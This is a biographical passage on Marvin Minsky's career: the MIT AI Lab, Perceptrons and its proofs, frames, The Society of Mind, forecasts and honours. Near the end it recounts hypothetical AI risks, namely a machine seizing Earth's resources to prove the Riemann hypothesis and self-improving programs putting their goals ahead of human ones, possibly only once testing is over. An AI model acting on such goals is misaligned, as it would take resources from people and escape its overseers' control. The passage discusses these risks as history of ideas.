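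Chiou and colleagues describe this as a hundred times what the group had received before, but if Moses was right about the $50,000, the increase was about fifteenfold. Minsky called the following decade a golden age, in which the group did whatever it thought best.

By then Minsky had a new partner, Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had spent five years in Geneva working on child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget. *Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, Putnam and colleagues, 1964) lists Papert among the group's members. Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that he disliked making management decisions, so he and Papert shared the job, as he and McCarthy had, and whoever was in that day made the decisions. Russell Noftsker, an engineer, handled most of the daily administration.

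Minsky was good at finding talented people and leaving them alone. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, wandered in and wrote a randomly connected neural network that learned to play tic-tac-toe. When Minsky appeared, Sussman expected to be thrown out, but Minsky offered to pay him and asked why the network was random. Sussman said he didn't want it to have any preconceptions. Minsky replied that it did have them, but Sussman didn't know what they were.

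### Robots and Logo

By January 1959, Minsky was designing a mechanical hand with Shannon and another member, Daniel Bobrow. Heinrich Ernst, a student, got one working under computer control about three years later. It found objects by touch, and Minsky next wanted to guide a hand with a camera. This was very hard because a camera supplies only a grid of brightness values, from which the program has to work out which edges belong to which object. By 1970 Patrick Winston, Berthold Horn and others had a system that looked at a structure of toy blocks and built a copy of it.

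Winston also wrote a program that learned what an arch was from examples and near misses. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) discussed vision and this kind of learning together, since both require a description of how an object's parts fit together. Useful robots remained a long way off. At Stanford, McCarthy had proposed that a robot would assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years, and in 1989 he said that nobody had done it yet.

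Logo, a programming language for children, was mostly Papert's project at MIT. He had created it in 1967 with Wallace Feurzeig and Cynthia Solomon at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge. A child uses it to steer a "turtle", a small robot or a mark on a screen. The turtle draws a square by going forward 100 steps and turning right 90 degrees, four times. To draw a pentagon, the child has to discover that each turn must be 72 degrees, because the five turns have to add up to 360.

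Minsky spent three years building a personal computer that ran Logo and displayed moving pictures, but he never wrote it up. Web of Stories' *How computers developed at MIT* also credits him with the first turtle. In his own account of the laboratory, he credited Papert with the ideas about education and didn't mention the turtle.

Minsky's own research was mostly theoretical. In January 1963 he was working on pattern recognition and neural networks with Selfridge, on a version of the advice taker with a student, and on a book about the theory of computation. Other people wrote the best-known programs, including Bobrow's, which solved algebra problems stated in English, and Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, which let him draw on a computer screen. Minsky helped choose the problems and get the money, and he trained many of the researchers. Fifteen of his first twenty students became professors.

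### A separate laboratory

The AI group never fit well into Project MAC. Corbató's team was building a dependable service for many users, while the AI group wanted a fast machine for its own experiments. By the late 1960s, Saltzer recalled, a new time-sharing system called Multics was "soaking up all of the money". In 1970 Minsky complained that his group was running out of space and threatened to ask ARPA to separate the group's funds from the rest. The group already had its own computer system, so independence changed little. Winston, then a graduate student, said that he and the others hardly noticed.

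Wiesner's announcement named Minsky and Papert as co-directors and listed ARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation as funders. By then ARPA was becoming more demanding. McCarthy said that from about 1970 it wanted to know what researchers would do for it in the next two years. He said it also claimed to have abolished robotics because it wanted "things that go bang", but that the work it funded changed much less than its official doctrine. His own laboratory never dropped robotics.

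Minsky remembered more interference. He said ARPA tried to influence the content of proposals, and suggested this was because too few brilliant young people were willing to spend time in Washington. Two former members of his group, Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, had done so earlier. Changes in personnel may explain some of the difference, but McCarthy's account suggests that policy changed too. Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which required military research money to go to projects with a direct military purpose.

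Neither Minsky nor Papert could deal with the new demands, so they made Winston director. MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston* dates this to 1972, two years after Winston's doctorate, but other accounts give 1973. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, dated June 1973, has Minsky and Papert's names on it, but this doesn't settle the date because they could have kept writing proposals after Winston took over.

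### Perceptrons

Minsky and Papert had meanwhile spent several years on the mathematics of Rosenblatt's perceptron, and they published the results in *Perceptrons* (1969). In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold. It learns by adjusting its weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt had shown that this procedure always finds suitable weights if any exist, and Minsky and Papert investigated which tasks have such weights.

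Sometimes they don't. Suppose that a unit has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should fire when exactly one of them is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, four conditions must hold:

- With both inputs off, the unit must stay silent, so θ ≥ 0.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ > θ.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

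Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot produce weights that satisfy all the conditions.

The book's main results concern a more powerful machine, which takes as input a picture of n points, each black or white. The machine has a layer of detectors, each of which can compute any function of up to k points. A single unit then adds up the detectors' weighted outputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that this machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if k = n, so at least one detector must receive input from the whole picture.

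The proof uses the fact that only the number of black points matters. If the machine works, averaging its weighted sum over every rearrangement of the points still gives the right answers. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. As m goes from 0 to n, the polynomial must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. With two inputs, the graph has to go up and come down again, which a straight line cannot do.

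Minsky and Papert also showed that no single value of k is enough, for pictures of every size, to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. A small detector covers only a fragment of the picture, and two figures can contain the same fragments even though only one is all in one piece.

These theorems do not apply to networks with more layers. Three units can detect "exactly one of two": the first fires if at least one input is on, the second if both are on, and the third if the first fires and the second doesn't. Another group of three can combine the result with a third input, another can add a fourth, and so on. For 400 points, this takes 399 groups, or 1,197 units, and no unit needs more than two inputs.

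Minsky and Papert knew that additional layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", although they called it an important research problem to find out whether this was right. Their expectation turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the error-based training method that today's large networks use. It can train every layer if the units respond smoothly rather than only firing or not firing. The deep-learning models that Lindquist discussed with Zewe in 2026 have many layers, as do the networks that underlie today's leading AI systems.

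### Did the book hold back neural networks?

When neural networks revived in the 1980s, some of their supporters blamed *Perceptrons* for the field's earlier decline. They said that readers had wrongly applied a theorem about single-layer networks to all networks, and that money and students had gone elsewhere. The timing fits, since there was little American funding for neural networks in the 1970s. Papert gave the accusation some support in a 1988 essay, "One AI or Many?", where he admitted that some hostility lay behind the book and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort.

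Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 edition that progress had nearly stopped before 1969 because the field lacked a good theory. There is evidence for this. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built perceptron-like machines, turned to a mobile robot in the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford failed to find a way to train networks with several layers and applied its methods to filtering signals instead. ARPA had also been giving the AI group a third of Project MAC's budget since 1963, so the book can't be the reason programs based on symbols had more money to begin with.

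Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the decline before 1969, because people in the field knew their arguments before the book came out. The two had circulated some of the results in a 1967 memorandum, "Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns". Minsky also had influence apart from the book through Licklider, Sutherland and Roberts, who each ran ARPA's computing office at some point, but this doesn't show that any of them turned down a neural-network proposal on his advice.

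Research on neural networks continued during the 1970s, with work by Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Paul Werbos described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but the method took more than a decade to become widely known. The reputation of *Perceptrons* may have contributed to the delay, though the computers of 1974 were also far too small for the networks that later made backpropagation successful. The book probably worsened a decline in the field that had already begun, at least in the United States.

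## Later theories, the Media Lab, public views and honours

*Perceptrons* consists largely of theorems. Most of Minsky's other writing on intelligence proposes ways to build a mind, with few proofs and, in the later books, few experiments.

### "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence"

Around 1960 Minsky was trying to write a book on the whole field, but people were discovering methods faster than he could write them down, as Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalled. He put what he had into one very long paper, which came out in January 1961. It divides the work of making a machine solve problems into five parts:

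- Search means trying possible solutions one after another.
- Pattern recognition means working out what kind of problem this is, so that the machine tries only methods that suit it.
- Learning means using what worked on similar problems before.
- Planning means breaking a hard problem into easier ones.
- Induction means drawing general conclusions from particular cases, so that the machine has some model of the world it is acting in.

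Minsky used arithmetic to show the value of planning. If a proof takes 20 steps and the machine has 10 choices at each step, a blind search may have to try 10²⁰ sequences, which would take about three million years at a million a second. If the machine already has four evenly spaced intermediate results, it needs only five searches of four steps each. Those require at most 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 tries, which take a twentieth of a second, but finding the intermediate results is difficult.

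The paper gave the field a fairly uniform vocabulary, and Minsky thought its long bibliography also made the subject look serious. Patrick Winston, his successor as director of the AI Laboratory, wrote in a profile for the Association for Computing Machinery that many people consider the paper a call to arms for a generation of researchers. Perhaps its most durable term is "credit assignment", which people who train neural networks still use.

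### The Turing lecture and frames

The ACM gave Minsky the Turing Award in 1969. In his lecture, "Form and Content in Computer Science", he argued that computer scientists were too concerned with formalism and that this held the subject back. He complained that people were polishing notations and definitions before they understood what they wanted to describe. He can't have been objecting to mathematics as such, because he had just published a book of theorems.

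He gave examples from three areas. In the theory of computation, he wanted to know more about practical trade-offs, such as how much time a program can save by using more memory. In programming, he thought people worried too much about the grammar of programming languages, and predicted that future languages would be "more concerned with goals and less with procedures". In education, he criticized the "new math" then common in American schools, which taught children formal ideas about sets when, in his view, they needed practice solving problems.

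Minsky's next major paper, "A Framework for Representing Knowledge" (1974), addressed how a machine could store ordinary knowledge so that the right piece is available when needed. His answer was the frame, a stored outline of a familiar situation. A frame has slots, and each slot holds a default value until a fact replaces it. For example, someone who opens a door expects a room with walls and a ceiling before seeing them, and would be startled to find a beach.

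Frames also help with stories. In an example that Minsky took from his student Eugene Charniak, Jane is going to Jack's birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, then shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing. Any reader understands that Jane wants to buy a present and can't afford one, although the story mentions neither presents nor money. A program with frames could reach the same conclusion like this:

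1. The words "birthday party" call up a frame. In Winston's version, it has slots for the person celebrated, the person's age, the location and the gifts.
2. By default, each guest brings a gift that the person will like. The kite fits this slot.
3. Getting a gift calls up another frame, for buying things, which has a slot for money. A child's money is in a piggy bank by default.
4. A full piggy bank rattles. This one doesn't, so the money slot is empty and the purchase fails.

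If Jack's invitation had asked for no presents, the program would have to give up the second step and everything that followed from it. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. Minsky made the point in an appendix, as part of an attack on the logical approach to common sense. His argument encouraged logicians to invent systems in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, which he may not have wanted. McCarthy published one in 1980, based on assuming as few exceptions as the known facts allow. Patrick Hayes, another supporter of logic, had argued a year earlier that ordinary logic could already do most of what frames did, in a different notation.

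Frames had the most direct practical use of all Minsky's later ideas, and engineers used them despite Hayes's criticism. In the 1980s many companies bought expert-system shells, kits for building programs that gave specialist advice. According to Winston, all the popular ones had tools for making frames. They also let one frame inherit from another, so a programmer who had described parties in general needed to add only what was special about a birthday party.

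### The Society of Mind

Minsky developed his best-known theory with Papert from the early 1970s. It came from their trouble with the block-building robot. One researcher tried to find objects by their edges, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decoration. Another tried to find surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only sometimes. Combining several methods made the robot more robust, though Minsky admitted that neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable. He concluded that a mind, too, must have many methods for everything it does and ways of switching between them when one fails.

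*The Society of Mind* (1986) is a collection of some 270 short essays built on this idea. Minsky's example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it only switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End stops the work when the tower is high enough. Add depends on Find, Get and Put, which in turn depend on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Find has to locate a block that is not already in the tower, so that Builder does not take apart what it has built. Together the agents build a tower, although each does something too simple for anyone to call intelligent.

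Agents can also conflict, and Minsky proposed that a conflict between two agents weakens the agent above them. Suppose the child's Play agent has switched on both Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down, while hunger is switching on Eat. While Builder and Wrecker block each other, Play weakens and Eat takes over, so the child leaves the blocks and goes to lunch. No inner self makes this choice. Minsky thought the idea of such a self was popular because it explains nothing and so lets people stop asking why they do things.

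The book also included his earlier theory of memory. In a 1979 paper he had suggested that when someone solves a problem, the brain attaches a "K-line", or "knowledge line", to the agents that were active at the time, and that a similar problem later reactivates them. In Winston's example, an elementary physics problem returns a student to a state of mind that includes Newton's laws, force diagrams and the role of friction.

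*The Emotion Machine* (2006) extended the theory to feelings. Minsky argued that an emotion is a way of thinking that switches some of the mind's resources on and others off. Anger, for example, may make a person quicker and less cautious. He described six levels of mental activity, from instinctive reactions to self-conscious emotions. He called "consciousness" a suitcase word because people pack so many processes into it. He told *Discover* magazine that the book was a plan for a machine, and that with five good programmers he could probably build it in three to five years. His students, including Push Singh, programmed parts of the theories in the two books, but nobody built the whole machine.

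### Can the theories be tested?

The theories in these books are hard to disprove. A theory with hundreds of mechanisms can explain almost any behaviour, and its author can add another mechanism whenever it fails. Minsky thought the complexity was unavoidable because evolution had built the brain by adding one makeshift repair after another. He said psychologists suffered from "physics envy" and were looking for a few simple laws.

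Minsky argued that computers had made complicated theories of the mind testable. Scientists had ignored Freud's theories, for example, because they were too complicated to check by watching people in controlled experiments. Now a programmer could simulate such a theory and see what it did, if its author described it clearly enough. Minsky told Discover that simulation was the only possible test for anything as complicated as a mind, and he complained that researchers often didn't report what their simulations had failed to do.

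In May 1993 Minsky spent a day with the science journalist John Horgan and suggested two further tests. Horgan (2026) writes in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that Minsky said a machine based on the right theory should be able to start as a baby and grow up by watching films and playing with things. Scientists could also compare the theory with a living brain once they had a scanner sharp enough to show every neuron, and Minsky imagined them watching for a thousand years.

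This is a reasonable answer for a theory that somebody can program, but *The Society of Mind* mostly isn't one, because it tends to describe what agents do without explaining how they do it. A successful simulation would also show only that a mind could work this way. The brain scans would have to show that human minds do, and no scanner of the kind Minsky wanted exists.

Minsky's prediction that no single method would give a machine common sense has been tested. In 2010 he told NOVA that no machine he had heard of could answer questions that required knowing that a string can pull but not push. Large language models now answer such questions easily, and each relies mainly on one kind of neural network. This is evidence against Minsky's view of how to build an intelligent machine, but weaker evidence against his view of what a mind contains, since training may produce many specialized parts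 inside one network.

### The Media Lab

In 1985 Minsky moved to the new MIT Media Lab. It had grown out of the Architecture Machine Group, which Nicholas Negroponte had started in MIT's architecture school in 1967 to study how people and computers could design things together. Negroponte founded the Media Lab with Wiesner, who had given McCarthy and Minsky their six graduate students in 1958. Papert also joined.

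Minsky's title changed after he moved to the Media Lab. The Franklin Institute lists him as Donner Professor of Science from 1974 to 1989 and as Toshiba Professor of Media Arts and Sciences from 1990. He also kept up his ties with the AI Laboratory, where he met Horgan in 1993, but he told Horgan that he did not consider the laboratory "a serious research institution at the moment".

At the Media Lab he taught, wrote *The Emotion Machine* and worked mainly on common sense. Early programs had done well at calculus and logic, but researchers then found that they couldn't write one that answered questions about a first-grade reading book. Minsky illustrated the problem to *Discover* with a question a three-year-old might ask: why do people want to stay dry in the rain when they are happy to get wet in the shower? Douglas Lenat, a researcher in Texas, had collected a couple of million facts such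 as "When it rains, you get wet" since 1984. Minsky's group was trying to collect the knowledge a small child would need. In a related project begun in 1999, Singh and others at the Media Lab asked volunteers on the internet to type in everyday facts.

Minsky found this work hard to fund. He said that government agencies wanted to know what a researcher would do in each month of a contract, whereas the National Science Foundation had once been able to support people rather than proposals. He was still an important teacher, and by 2001 he had mentored almost 90 postgraduate students, according to the Franklin Institute.

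The financier Jeffrey Epstein made his first gift to MIT in 2002, giving $100,000 to support Minsky's research, according to the institute's 2020 review of its dealings with him. Minsky also organized two academic symposia linked to Epstein, in 2002 and 2011, the second three years after Epstein's conviction for a sex offence.

### Forecasts of machine intelligence

Minsky's most famous forecast is probably one he didn't make, at least not in the form people repeat. In November 1970 Life magazine printed Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting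 to educate itself.

Minsky denied the quotation. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence in a review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the designers of the robot Shakey, also complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey hurrying from room to room, although by Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor.

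The forecast also doesn't fit what Minsky published under his own name. In a 1967 book on the theory of computation, he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is some 25 or 30 years, and in 2010 he told NOVA that he and others had once expected to need 30 or 40. The book is much better evidence of what he expected than the magazine, though its prediction was still too optimistic, since a generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s. By 1982, American Heritage (2001) reports, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

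American Heritage also quotes him as saying in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". This looks like a garbled version of a remark in the Life article, where Minsky says that if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance and, with luck, as pets. The Life remark is as uncertain as the rest of Darrach's quotations.

### Smarter successors

Minsky told Horgan in 1993 that people were "dressed up chimpanzees" and that the important thing was to grow, "not to remain in our own present stupid state". Writers often add that he wanted humanity to create beings smarter than itself. This is Horgan's summary, and it appears without quotation marks in both the 2026 article and the version Horgan published in 2016, when Minsky died.

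The summary is still fair. A former associate had advised Horgan not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times, and Minsky repeated this one. He told Discover that humans were not the end of evolution and that there was no point in building a machine that was just another person. He said an ageing population would need clever robots to do its housework, and better physicists might be useful if the sun died out. In 2010 he told NOVA that the main priority should be to make something intelligent enough to repair the universe, or to make a better one and jump into it. He added that this might sound silly to anyone who didn't live in the world of science fiction.

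He also saw dangers in AI. In the best-known example, people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would improve its chances, and the request doesn't require it to leave anything for anyone else, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* credits Minsky with the example, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook says he once suggested it. The Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. The example's date and original wording are therefore uncertain.

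Minsky (1984) definitely gave a related warning in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*. He returned to the prediction in his Turing lecture that programmers would one day state goals and leave the procedures to the machine, but he now thought this brought serious risks. The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more likely they are to find out too late that it has misunderstood them, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. People also deceive themselves about what they want. The greatest risk would come from programs that could improve themselves, because with such powerful machines the "slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. One of his illustrations was HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose appearance he had advised Stanley Kubrick on.

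Even so, Minsky called catastrophes like the Riemann one "hard to take seriously", because he was confident that people would test such a machine thoroughly before using it. Testing would catch a machine that misbehaved in the laboratory, but it would be less help with one that seized resources only when it had access to them. That is close to the case he had described in 1984, in which people notice the mistake when they can no longer turn back.

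### Honours

The table lists Minsky's main honours and the grounds for each. For the two academies and the award from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the grounds listed are general selection criteria.

| Year | Honour | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Turing Award | "Central role in creating, shaping, promoting, and advancing" artificial intelligence |
| 1973 | National Academy of Sciences | Distinguished original research |
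| 1989 | National Academy of Engineering | Distinguished contributions to engineering |
| 1990 | Japan Prize | Establishing artificial intelligence as an academic field and proposing fundamental theories |
| 1991 | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence | A career of consistently good research with several substantial results |
| 2001 | Benjamin Franklin Medal | Identifying the field's central problems, including how to represent knowledge |
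| 2013 | BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award | Work on machine learning, on robots that combine several abilities, and on frames |
| 2014 | Dan David Prize | Artificial intelligence, under the heading "the Digital Mind" |

Minsky received the Turing Award in 1969, though some accounts say 1970, probably because a journal printed his lecture that April. The award came five years before the frames paper, so it must have recognised earlier work, and its citation doesn't mention any particular result. The Japan Prize likewise rewarded him mainly for building a field. The BBVA Foundation was the most specific, since it named frames, and the Franklin Institute cited the problem that frames were meant to solve.

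Winston thought that Minsky's early fixed-point theorems foreshadowed his election to the National Academy of Sciences, and that SNARC foreshadowed his election to the National Academy of Engineering. This is a friend's interpretation, and Minsky's later work was enough to justify both elections. The Franklin Institute also lists a Rank Prize, probably for the confocal microscope, because the Rank Prizes cover only nutrition and optoelectronics.
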